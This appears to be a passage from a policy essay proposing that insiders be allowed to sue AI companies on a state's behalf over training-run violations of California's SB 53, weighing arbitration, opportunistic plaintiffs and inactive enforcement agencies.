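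A state law would still be subject to the federal ban on excessive fines, and Congress could preempt it, as the Great American AI Act might. Employers could also try to use arbitration agreements. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that federal law lets them send a PAGA plaintiff's own claim to arbitration, although California's courts have since allowed the plaintiff to keep suing over violations against colleagues. A state law could reduce that risk by making clear that the whole claim belongs to the state, which signed no arbitration agreement.

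### Opportunists and inactive agencies

The Kasowitz suit shows that a bounty can attract people who saw nothing themselves. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019) used it to argue that larger payouts have drawn in more "rogues" and their lawyers. Outsiders' rough estimates of training runs would make this problem worse, because a company might pay to settle a baseless suit just to keep its logs out of court. Allowing only people with first-hand evidence to sue would reduce the danger, because a few companies employ or hire nearly all such people.

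The Janssen case shows the opposite risk. According to Frier Levitt, the government declined to join, and two former saleswomen won the $1.6 billion judgment now under appeal. If the law had left the decision to the government alone, there would have been no trial. California's Attorney General, who alone can enforce SB 53's penalties, may decline a case because the evidence is poor, but also because the office is short of staff or the company is important to the state's economy. An insider cannot challenge that choice.

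A state could let insiders sue on its behalf but give the Attorney General the first chance to take the case. An insider would file a sealed complaint with first-hand evidence, and the Attorney General would have 65 days, the same period PAGA allows, to take over the case or ask a judge to dismiss it for stated reasons. If the office did neither, the insider could proceed alone. An engineer who filed on day 30 of the 116-day run could proceed on day 95, three weeks before the training ended.
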